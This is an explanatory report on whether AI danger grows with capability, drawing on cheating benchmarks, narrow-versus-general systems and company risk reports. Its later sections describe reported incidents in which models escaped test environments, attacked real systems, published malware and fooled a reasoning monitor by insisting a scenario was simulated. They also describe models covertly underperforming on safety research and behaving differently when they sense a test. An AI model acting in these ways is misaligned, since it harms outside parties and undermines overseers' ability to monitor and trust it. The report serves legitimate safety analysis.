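Leading models still differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Fable 5.2 had the highest score on Epoch AI's capability index in November, but its cheating rate fell between the other two.

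GPT-6.2 Astra would rank among the safest models on cheating, but far behind Google's Gemini 4 Argon on guessing. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum effort setting, guessed on 59% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly, instead of admitting that it did not know. The firm's October figure for Gemini 4 Argon was 4%.

The guessing rate can also mislead, because it leaves out the questions a model gets right. Suppose one model answers 70% of questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest, while another answers 40% correctly and guesses on 30% of the rest. The first model's guessing rate is nearly twice as high, but both give wrong answers to about 18% of all questions, so they are about equally risky for someone who relies on every answer.

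A model's pleasant tone can hide unsafe advice. In tests by Iranmanesh and colleagues, an AI judge gave GPT-6.1 Sol 4.76 out of 5 for tone but only 3.08 for the safety of its advice. The open model Kimi K2.6 scored almost the same for safety, at 3.06, though its suggestions were much harder for users to carry out. Across the 15 models, tone scores exceeded safety scores by more when the advice was better overall. Some of the weakest models may have avoided dangerous suggestions only because they said very little. Stronger models offered more detailed and sympathetic help, but some of it could get a person hurt. For example, models told a woman who was being pressured to marry her rapist that she should call the local police.

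## Narrow and general systems compared

The chatbots and agents in those comparisons are all fairly general, so ranking them reveals little about what breadth adds to danger. The effect of breadth is easier to see when they are compared with systems that do only one job. The table places some real systems roughly by how well they do their work and how many kinds of work they can do.

| | Narrow | General |
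|---|---|---|
| Capable | AlphaFold, Waymo's cars, software for designing drugs and proteins | GPT-6.2, Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Weak | The Dutch tax authority's fraud-risk model | The smallest chat models, such as Llama 1B |

The cell for capable, narrow systems contains both one of the most useful tools in biology and software that could help someone design a poison, so a system's place in the table does not determine how dangerous it is. The danger of a narrow system depends a lot on whether people get hurt when it fails at its job or when it succeeds.

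### When failure is what hurts people

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Finding one shape in a laboratory could take months or years. DeepMind has released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and two of its researchers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. When AlphaFold gets a shape wrong, the result is usually a wasted experiment, so better accuracy means fewer wasted experiments. AlphaFold also takes no actions, and a biologist decides what to do with each prediction.

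Waymo's cars are narrow too, but they act without a driver, so their mistakes can kill. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) that the cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, over more than 270 million driverless miles. At that rate, they could drive more than five times as many miles as human drivers before being in as many injury crashes. A more capable system doing a fixed job can therefore do less harm, even if it is used much more. The analysis is Waymo's own, and it compares the cars with people rather than with earlier versions of the software, so it does not show that every update made them safer.

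A low crash rate over past miles is weak evidence of how much harm a software fault could do in a single day. Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, whereas a fault in shared software can appear in many cars on the same day. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways after several of them entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions.

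The response was simpler because the system was narrow. The state barred the cars from freeways, and they continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Regulators would find it harder to block a single use of a general model.

### When success is what hurts people

Greater capability makes a system more dangerous when its job can be turned to harmful ends. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022), in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, tested whether a system for designing medicines could also design poisons. It generated known chemical weapons and many new molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. The researchers did not synthesize any of them.

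This is good evidence that a system does not need breadth to make a very severe harm conceivable, but much weaker evidence about expected harm. Some of the predictions may have been wrong, and to turn a listed molecule into a weapon, someone would still have to obtain materials, make the substance and survive handling it. The design system could do none of that. A person would have to supply the missing breadth, and few people have both the skills and the wish to use them this way.

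Developers cannot easily remove the hazard from drug-design software. It has to predict toxicity well to help chemists avoid toxic medicines, so reducing that ability would also make it worse at designing safe drugs.

Similar concerns apply to biological design tools, which propose new proteins or genetic sequences, or predict what they will do. Bengio and colleagues report that nearly a quarter of the best-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, that most of those are fully open source, and that only 3% of the 375 tools in one survey have any safeguards. Potential for misuse is a judgement about what a tool could contribute, not a count of people who have tried to misuse it. Judging by these figures, makers of narrow tools seem to take fewer precautions than makers of leading chatbots, perhaps because most users of narrow tools are specialists.

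General models may change who those users are. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, testers found before the OpenAI model's release in June 2026 that it could reproduce published biological AI tools and carry out protein-design work when OpenAI's content filters were switched off. If a general model can rebuild and run a specialized tool, a lack of expertise is less of a barrier to using that tool. But these tests did not measure what beginners could do with the model, and beginners in the earlier laboratory trial gained little from AI.

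The line between narrow and general systems is blurred. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, would count a model limited to biology as general-purpose if it can do enough different tasks, such as solving chemical synthesis equations and writing treatment plans. By that definition, some of the tools in the table's left-hand column belong in the right-hand one. AlphaFold and the drug-design system are easier to classify because each does essentially one task.

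### A weak system with wide reach

The Dutch tax authority's fraud-risk model was neither capable nor broad. From 2013 the authority used it to assign risk scores to childcare benefit applications, as Amnesty International describes in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Applicants without Dutch citizenship got higher scores. An official reviewed the high-scoring applications, but the system gave no reason for the score. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and made many of them repay everything they had received, in some cases because of a small mistake on a form. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

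The invented figures below show how such a system does its damage. Each model screens 100,000 applications, of which 1,000 are fraudulent.

| Invented figures | Weak model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Honest families wrongly flagged | 9,900 (10%) | 990 (1%) |
| Fraudulent applications flagged | 800 | 800 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 7% | 45% |

If officials treat a flag as proof, the weak model harms ten times as many honest families as the better one, so capability again reduces harm if everything else stays the same. But if officials investigate the weak model's flags properly and accept the better model's without checking, the better model does more harm, because 990 honest families lose their benefits, while the 9,900 flagged by the weak model mostly suffer only a delay. The better model is also easier to trust, because its flags are right nearly half the time and the weak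 model's are nearly always wrong.

The model was only part of the Dutch scandal. Officials also pursued families through investigations of whole childcare agencies and applied the repayment rules very harshly, which a better algorithm would not have fixed. The model added reach, because it sorted applications from across the country, and its apparent objectivity made bad guesses look like findings. In terms of the expected-harm product, there were very many opportunities for harm, and almost nothing stopped an error from causing it.

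Governments gave this system power over people's incomes, and nobody gave AlphaFold anything comparable, so the case does not show that weak systems are more dangerous than strong ones. It does rule out ranking the danger of systems in different jobs by capability and breadth alone. It also fits poorly with Aguirre's account, in which risk comes mainly from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence, because this system had little of any of them.

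### Taking one skill out of a general model

These cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of breadth. An experiment would remove a single dangerous skill from a general model and leave the rest alone. The Chinese company Moonshot came close to this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model it was about to let anyone download.

Moonshot noticed that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily with further training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the rise to security material in the general data from an intermediate stage of training and to security tasks in the later reinforcement learning. It removed both, kept ordinary coding tasks, and compared the resulting model with a version trained on everything. For the comparison, it used its own test, which gives a model three attempts to take control of real software through a recently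 disclosed flaw.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Removing the data lowered the model's score by 9.5 percentage points. The version that kept the data scored 57 points higher than K3, and the released version scored 48 points higher, about five sixths of that gain. Moonshot's removal of the data made the released model worse at hacking than it would otherwise have been, but it is still far better at it than K3.

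A determined attacker could make up much of the difference by trying again. Suppose every task is equally hard and each attempt is independent. Then the released model succeeds on about 43% of single attempts and the unfiltered one on about 54%. With five attempts, the released model would solve about 94% of the tasks, more than the unfiltered version solves with three. This overstates how much retrying helps, because real tasks differ in difficulty and a model that has failed a task three times is more likely to fail it again. Even so, a reduction of this size seems more likely to slow attackers than to stop them.

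One possible reason so much of the skill survived is that hacking is largely programming. A model that can read unfamiliar code, guess what it does and test the guess has most of what it needs to exploit a flaw. Moonshot's filters may also have missed some of the security material. The removal applied only to later training, so it would not have erased what the model had already learned. A single comparison is not enough to separate these explanations. Better filtering would help if the filters missed material, but if hacking is mostly programming, a developer could remove the skill only by making the model worse at something that customers pay for.

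K3 did well on general benchmarks but poorly at hacking, which hints that a system's general ability may not predict its hacking ability. The US standards agency NIST found that K3 never gained full control of a target in 41 ExploitBench trials, while the models best at hacking averaged 20 out of 41. Those 41 failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, which is still well below the best models' average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 may have learned mostly from answers written by Anthropic's Claude, whose filters block advanced hacking requests, so K3's training would have contained few examples of that skill. This is a conjecture, although a US government adviser has accused K3's developer, Moonshot, of copying from an Anthropic model in this way.

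If the conjecture is right, missing data kept K3 comparatively narrow only for a while. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task, and reports gains in every one. The hacking score rose too, even though the company had removed the security data. K3 was not harmless even when its hacking score was low. Constantin (2026) notes in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that K3 had escaped from a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online.

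The removal may matter more when compared with what attackers could already get. DeepSeek's model scored 85.7% on the same test, between the two versions of K3.1 Pro, so only the unfiltered version would have given people using downloaded models more hacking skill than DeepSeek's did. Moonshot says it did not want a freely available model to advance the state of the art in hacking, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Maier points out that outsiders cannot check this, because the test is internal.

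### A general model that does specialists' work

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins using only reasoning and ordinary code. Biologists normally use specialized models for this, such as RFdiffusion, which generates protein shapes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* also reports laboratory evidence that some of the designs bound to the proteins they were meant for, across five targets.

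In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins, and specialized models then supplied the sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound to their target. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (凤凰网, 2026) compares this with the 19% in RFdiffusion's original paper. The gap is too large to be chance alone, but the two studies used different targets and methods, so their results aren't directly comparable. Results also varied widely between targets. One accounted for 18 of the 35 successes and another for only one, according to *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (oaoage, 2026).

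Tests on computers put general models closer to the specialists, and sometimes ahead of them.

| Task | General model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Building a protein around a fixed structural feature | 43.7% (internal OpenAI model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a specified overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina, a specialist) |
| Predicting how a small molecule fits a protein | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L, a specialist) |
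| Ranking mutations by their effect on stability (score) | 0.57 (GPT-6.2) | 0.41 (GPT-5.6, an earlier general model) |

The best results came mostly from a research model that OpenAI has not released. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on the first task. The models were weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, the task AlphaFold was built for, and OpenAI cautions that the models may have memorized some of the benchmark answers. Binding is only an early step towards a useful protein, let alone a harmful one.

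The danger this adds depends on what was available before. Anyone can download RFdiffusion, so an expert who wanted to misuse protein design already had a good tool. A general model is more convenient because users can describe the position and shape they want in ordinary language, and it can also explain the biology and write the code. Breadth here mainly helps people who could not have used the specialized tool. How much it helps them is unknown, because the experiments used a professional laboratory and measured the proteins rather than users' performance.

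### Can a capable general model stay narrow?

Both cases suggest that leaving out the obvious training data may not prevent a general model from learning a skill. The GPT-6 models appear to combine mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology when they design a protein. A company that removed every paper on protein design from its training data would still train its model on all four subjects, just as Moonshot still trained its model on programming. The more a skill depends on others that a general model needs, the more likely the model is to learn it without training data on the skill itself.

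Some dangerous knowledge, such as a particular recipe or an unpublished measurement, takes a lot of effort to work out from general principles, so removing it might do more good. Neither Moonshot nor OpenAI tested knowledge of that sort. OpenAI did not remove anything, so its result shows that a general model can design proteins but not where that skill came from. To find out, OpenAI would have to train a second model without the relevant biology and see how well it designed proteins.

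The Moonshot comparison comes closer to the four-version experiment described earlier because it compares two versions of one model, one with some of its training removed. But Moonshot tested only the skill it was trying to reduce, not whether the narrower version caused less harm, attempted fewer harmful acts or became less useful to defenders, who need the same skill to find flaws in old code. It also compared only one pair of training runs, so part of the 9.5-point difference could be due to chance. Finally, the score applies only to the model as released. Someone who downloads it could train it on security material again, which takes more effort than removing refusals but doesn't require Moonshot's data.

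Developers can also leave the skill in place and restrict who can use it. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards for a life sciences model. With such access, a company could give verified biologists a capable specialist model while its general model refuses the riskiest requests. This limits what most users can do without making the general model less capable. It works only while the company controls access, so it was not an option for the downloadable version of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

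## Successive models and incidents in real use

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to an entire general model. Claude Mythos Preview was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to partners who maintain important software, for defensive work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests, states that Mythos Preview was the company's best-aligned released model on essentially every measure it had, yet probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released.

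Anthropic's later releases show whether that pattern continued. Following one developer avoids comparing careful companies with careless ones, but Anthropic is judging its own products and has changed its tests over time.

### Why a better-behaved model can carry more risk

Anthropic compares Mythos Preview to a seasoned mountain guide. Such a guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice does, because people hire her for harder climbs and she can take them to the most dangerous places.

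| Invented figures for one year | Novice, gentle hills | Seasoned guide, high peaks | Seasoned guide, gentle hills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbs | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Serious mistakes per climb | 1 in 20 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that a mistake kills a client | 1% | 20% | 1% |
| Expected deaths | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.004 |

The seasoned guide on the high peaks makes a fifth as many mistakes as the novice on the hills but causes four times as many deaths. If she worked on the hills, she would cause a fifth as many deaths as the novice. The comparison supports the claim that danger grows when people give better systems harder jobs, but not that it grows when use stays the same.

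Anthropic gives three reasons for the higher risk, which affect different parts of the expected-harm product. A more capable model can do more damage when it acts badly, which raises severity. Its work is often hard for an ordinary user to follow, so people catch fewer harmful steps and more of them succeed. People also give it more freedom and check it less, which adds opportunities for harm and helps harmful steps succeed. Better alignment lowers only the chance of an attempt. The first two reasons would apply even if people used the model as they had used the one before it, so the comparison with guides covers only part of the argument.

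Anthropic's internal experience fits this account. The company saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions of Mythos Preview. In one test, a simulated user told the model to try to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model reached the internet and sent the message. It then posted details of its method on several public websites, which nobody had asked it to do. Another time, a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation job, and it shut down all similar jobs for every user, despite warnings to be careful. In a third case, it edited files without permission and kept the changes out of the edit history.

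Even these versions were less prone to unwanted actions than Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model. But they were also far more skilled, so any unwanted actions they did attempt could achieve more. Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in Firefox into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so reliably in a later test that left out some of the browser's defences.

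Anthropic had little warning from its tests. The model passed a 24-hour alignment review before the company let staff use it widely. Its automated audits during training did not accurately imitate the long sessions on networked computers in which the incidents happened.

### What a "very low" rating rests on

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic used evidence about the model's alignment to judge how likely it was to attempt harm, and evidence about the company's own monitoring and security to judge how likely an attempt was to succeed. The rating excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse.

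The assessment covers six ways the model could help cause a later disaster, such as sabotaging safety research, planting security holes for future models to use, or copying itself to computers outside the company. For each, Anthropic lists its reasons for confidence and grades them all "weak" or "moderate", and none "strong".

Several partial protections can add up to a good one, but only if they fail on different attempts. Suppose three protections each stop four in five harmful attempts. If they fail independently, 1 attempt in 125 gets past all three, but if they all miss the same attempts, 1 in 5 does.

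Anthropic's protections could fail together because many of the arguments for them depend on the same assumption, that Mythos Preview is bad at keeping secrets and would have revealed any hidden goals in testing, in its written reasoning or in daily use. A model better at concealment would weaken all these arguments at once, even if it behaved no worse. Anthropic accepts this and says it is less confident in its assessment than it was for earlier models, partly because Mythos Preview is more capable.

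The company also expects it would rate a much more capable model with the same tendencies as riskier. It concludes that it has to improve its protections faster, not just keep them at the same level.

### How later models compared

In June 2026 Anthropic released its most capable model so far in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had filters that blocked risky work in fields such as hacking and biology. Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, had fewer filters. The company used the same pair of names for later versions. The table gives Anthropic's judgements from its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and from its cards for Opus 5 (2026), Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026) and Opus 5.5 (2026).

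| Model | Released in 2026 | Measured behaviour | Risk from misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | Best so far | Very low, but higher than before |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June | Slightly behind Mythos Preview | Very low |
| Opus 5 | July | No new concerning properties | Judged against Fable 5's "very low" |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September | Slightly worse than Opus 5, better than Mythos 5 | Low |
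| Opus 5.5 | September | Best scores so far on the main audit | Low |

Measured behaviour did not consistently improve or worsen as newer models became more capable. Mythos 5 was more capable than Mythos Preview but behaved slightly worse, while Mythos 5.1 was more capable than Mythos 5 and behaved better. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on many capability tests, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that it got the best scores of any model on the company's audit, which uses thousands of simulated scenarios.

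A single verdict on a model's behaviour also hides where it does well and where it does badly. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit limits or falsely claim that it had finished a task, but more likely to state things it knew to be false when instructed to. Opus 5.5 did best on the audit, but when tested as an agent without its production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. A company could therefore report progress against misalignment while its model became easier to misuse.

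The risk rating rose only once in this period, from "very low" to "low", when Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. The company had just disclosed several incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems during tests, and it attributes the new rating to the uncertainty these incidents created. Mythos 5 was no more dangerous in August than in June, but Anthropic knew more about it. The higher rating is therefore better evidence that Anthropic was too confident in its earlier ones than that each new model is more dangerous. However, the report also covered a more capable, unreleased model, as SiliconANGLE noted in *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

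Another of the report's ratings rose for a reason unrelated to capability. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a gap in its filters that it had overlooked for eleven months, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, and their misalignment rating stayed at "low". *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), tentatively agreed with the rating but complained that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides such ratings largely by feel. Outsiders have had little to check the ratings against. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's own report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it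 redacted nothing.

Good audit scores have also become harder to interpret. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, LessWrong, 2026) collects the company's figures for how often a model internally treated an audit scenario as a test and let that affect a real choice. The share was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic gave little indication of whether the models behaved better or worse as a result. Mythos 5.1 was also among the best models the company had tested at doing side tasks undetected, which weakens the assumption behind the "very low" rating in April.

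### Models that reached real systems

The incidents behind the August rating took place in hacking exercises, in which testers hide secret data on a practice network and ask a model to find it. The instructions said there was no internet access, but an outside company that built the exercises had left the connection open by mistake. The models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking, which is standard in such tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases. The Opus 4.6 case dates from January, but Anthropic disclosed it only in September, after issuing the August rating.

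| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Internal research model | Broke into other people's accounts | Decided it was on a copy of the internet, and stopped when it realized it was wrong |
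| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public library | Kept stating that it was in a simulation and carried on |

No model had to break out of anything in the four incidents, and Anthropic believes that none of them would have happened if the exercises had been properly isolated. A model also didn't need to be the strongest of its time to cause trouble once online, since Opus 4.6 did so and was well behind Mythos 5.

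Capability mattered more for how far a model got. To publish a package on PyPI, the library from which most Python software is installed, Mythos 5 needed an email address. It first tried to get money for a phone number by using payment credentials and looking for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked, opened an account and published three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. A weaker model would probably have stopped before getting that far.

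Capability alone does not explain when the models attacked or stopped. The clearest evidence about propensity comes from comparing Mythos 5 with the internal research model, because the two were about equally capable. When Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its attack and made it plainer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model had stopped on its own, but it continued in most reruns, so its good behaviour may have been luck. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorized the attack.

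Anthropic came to see the incidents as more serious. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly wrote that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were interpreting the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and that they were reckless about harm. It still did not consider this a new kind of misalignment. The models were pursuing their assigned tasks, did not hide what they did and did not coordinate with one another.

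How often models behave this way depends heavily on the situation. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 records of test runs in which a model might have reached the internet found six runs with attacks on real systems, or about 1 in 23,500. Most of the runs searched presumably gave the model no reason to attack an outsider. But when Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

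Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did the same in about 30% of runs. Mythos 5.1 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos 5, so in this case a more capable model was much less likely to act harmfully. Mythos 5.1's attempts would have to succeed about 2.7 times as often, or do 2.7 times the damage, to cause the same expected harm as Mythos 5's. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the scenario was simulated, so they might behave better in reality.

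A separate incident is a reason for caution about that excuse. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. In 9 of 43 runs, the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) judged the incident serious, although it had caused no real-world harm.

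Researchers at the institute then recreated the exercise as a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in set-ups where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but other companies' models gave similar results. The researchers advise testers to treat bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

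Such reasoning can also mislead the systems meant to catch bad behaviour. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads models' reasoning after the fact. It caught the other models' attacks but missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. A company that relied on after-the-fact monitoring would have had weaker protection against Mythos 5 than against the other models.

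### OpenAI's incidents and its pause

Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's agents had also escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Anthropic calls one case the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident (Hugging Face hosts AI models and data) and based one of its own tests on parts of the attack. The attack had several linked stages, so it required skill as well as a gap in containment.

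In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a lapse in which a research model gained limited internet access. Axios had reported that the company also paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August.

The September pause was a response to the access itself, so the event is mainly evidence about containment. How much it shows about capability depends on which models could have exploited the gap in the barriers. The newest model's skill hardly mattered if any model could have used the gap, but if only the newest could have found it, barriers that held for one generation may not hold for the next.

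OpenAI has since cut off live internet access during training of its leading models, and it can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It also has its strongest models continually test the barriers, so the skills that help a model find a way out can also help its developer fix weaknesses first.

### Poor work that looks like ordinary failure

A model can also cause harm by doing less than it could. OpenAI staff noticed that GPT-6 Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles when they gave it safety research. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes how the company tested this with matched coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI framed the work as safety research, and about 16% when OpenAI framed it as capabilities research. The earlier and less capable GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially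 no gap.

This is evidence that a stronger model can show a harmful tendency that a weaker one lacked. But it comes from one pair of models, which also differed in their training. OpenAI found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning but could not identify the exact cause.

The drop was associated with ethical doubts about the work, which included tasks such as teaching models to evade monitors. As far as anyone can tell, the model was not motivated by a wish for power. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. The concealment was dangerous because researchers may abandon an idea if they wrongly think they have tried it properly.

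A gap of this size is hard to notice because models fail most of these items anyway, so one more failure looks normal. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 16% at the usual significance level, a team would need about 490 graded items of each kind. It would also have to suspect a problem before it ran the comparison.

OpenAI's staff noticed the behaviour, which its monitors mostly missed. Anthropic expected something similar in April, when it assessed the risk that a model might quietly do bad safety research. It rated monitoring as a weak protection and relied more on researchers, who watch the quality of the model's work closely. Their scrutiny may weaken as models take over more of the research and people read less of it. The harm would then show up later, as weaker safeguards on more capable models.

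### What incident databases count

Companies and a government institute found the incidents above by searching their own records. Most public counts don't come from such searches. The AI Incident Database, for example, is run by a nonprofit and collects cases of harm or near harm that people submit, largely from news reports.

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* gives 233 AI incidents for 2024, a record and 56% more than the year before. That implies about 149 for 2023, but the previous year's edition gave only 123. The 2023 total grew by a fifth between editions, presumably because people added old cases late. The count for the most recent year is therefore likely to be too low.

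Use has grown even faster. According to Tech.eu, ChatGPT went from 100 million weekly users in 2023 to more than 800 million in October 2025, nearly tripling each year. If overall AI use grew at that rate in 2024, a 56% rise in incidents would mean incidents per user fell by almost half. This may overstate the fall, because the database also includes self-driving cars, facial recognition and faked videos, whose use may not have grown as fast as ChatGPT's.

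Changes in reporting also make the trend harder to read. If journalists covered 5% of incidents one year and 10% the next, the count would double with no change in harm. In some incidents, no victim knows what happened, so a database that depends on the news can miss them. Anthropic found the attack by Opus 4.6 in August, seven months after it took place, and only because it was assembling records for METR.

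Incident counts also give minor and severe harms equal weight. One entry might concern a rude answer from a chatbot, and another the tens of thousands of Dutch families whom the tax authority wrongly accused. To test whether capability matters, researchers would need to know which model was involved in each incident, how much people used it for that purpose, and how bad the harm was. News reports often don't name the model, and reporters seldom know how much it was used.

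### Harms that need little capability

Some of the gravest harms alleged against AI involve systems far less capable than the most advanced models. Character.AI ran a service where people talk to chatbots playing characters, often as friends or romantic partners. Families sued the company over the deaths of underage users, and it declared bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. These claims are allegations, and it is hard to establish what part a chatbot played in someone's death.

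If the allegations are right, the harm did not depend on skill at science or hacking. A companion chatbot needs to be fluent, agreeable and available at any hour, and models met those requirements years ago. There are also many opportunities for such harm. A third of the more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 surveyed by Gallup in 16 countries had used AI as a companion, 404 Media reported in November 2026. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, although this may be because lonely people are more likely to seek such a friend.

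Greater capability could increase or reduce this kind of harm. A better model may detect sooner that a user is in danger, but it may also be more absorbing to talk to. Anthropic found that Mythos 5, although it was the most capable model the company had trained at the time, had got worse in some respects at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company largely fixed the problem in its own app by changing the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Another company that built a companion app on the same model would have had to write such instructions itself.

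## Expert judgement and the rules built on the claim

Lawmakers rely partly on experts to assess the most severe harms, because incident records cannot include a catastrophe that has never happened and nobody can run an experiment to produce one. Experts can combine evidence that no single study brings together, and some have worked with models the public has not seen. But agreement among many experts is weaker evidence if they did not reach their views independently.

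### A consensus and a survey

The Singapore Consensus sets research priorities for AI safety. More than 100 people from 13 countries, including staff of leading AI companies and government institutes, contributed to the latest edition (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). It states that risks "generally increase with high autonomy, high generality, and high domain intelligence", that is, with autonomy, breadth and capability, and that systems with all three are the hardest to align or control. It describes AlphaFold and a robotic lawn mower as easy to control because each has only one of these properties. It adds that a future self-driving car better than any human driver would have two, but that the risk of losing control of it would be negligible because it lacks breadth.

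All these examples concern loss of control, so the passage supports the claim about misalignment better than the claims about error and misuse. A lawn mower can still cut someone's foot, and a narrow tool for designing molecules can still help a poisoner. The passage's diagram comes from Aguirre's essay, which is evidence that his account is widely accepted but not an independent argument for it. Contributors commented on drafts over several rounds, but that doesn't mean each of them endorsed every sentence.

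Shared assumptions can greatly reduce the benefit of asking many experts. Suppose 100 experts read the same papers and attend the same meetings, so the errors in their judgements have a correlation of 0.5. The average of their judgements is then about as informative as the average of two independent judgements. With a correlation of 0.1, it is about as informative as the average of nine.

Surveys can reach researchers who do not work on safety. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted. Some respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species, and their median answer was 5%. Others answered a version that specified human inability to control advanced AI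 as the cause, and their median was 10%. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. The wording evidently affected the answers, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

Neither question was about whether danger grows with capability. Someone could answer 5% because they expect capable systems to be dangerous, or because they expect careless people to misuse mediocre ones. The answers also predate every model that reasons at length before replying. But they show that concern about extreme outcomes was common among AI researchers well before the incidents of 2026.

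### Warnings from inside the laboratories

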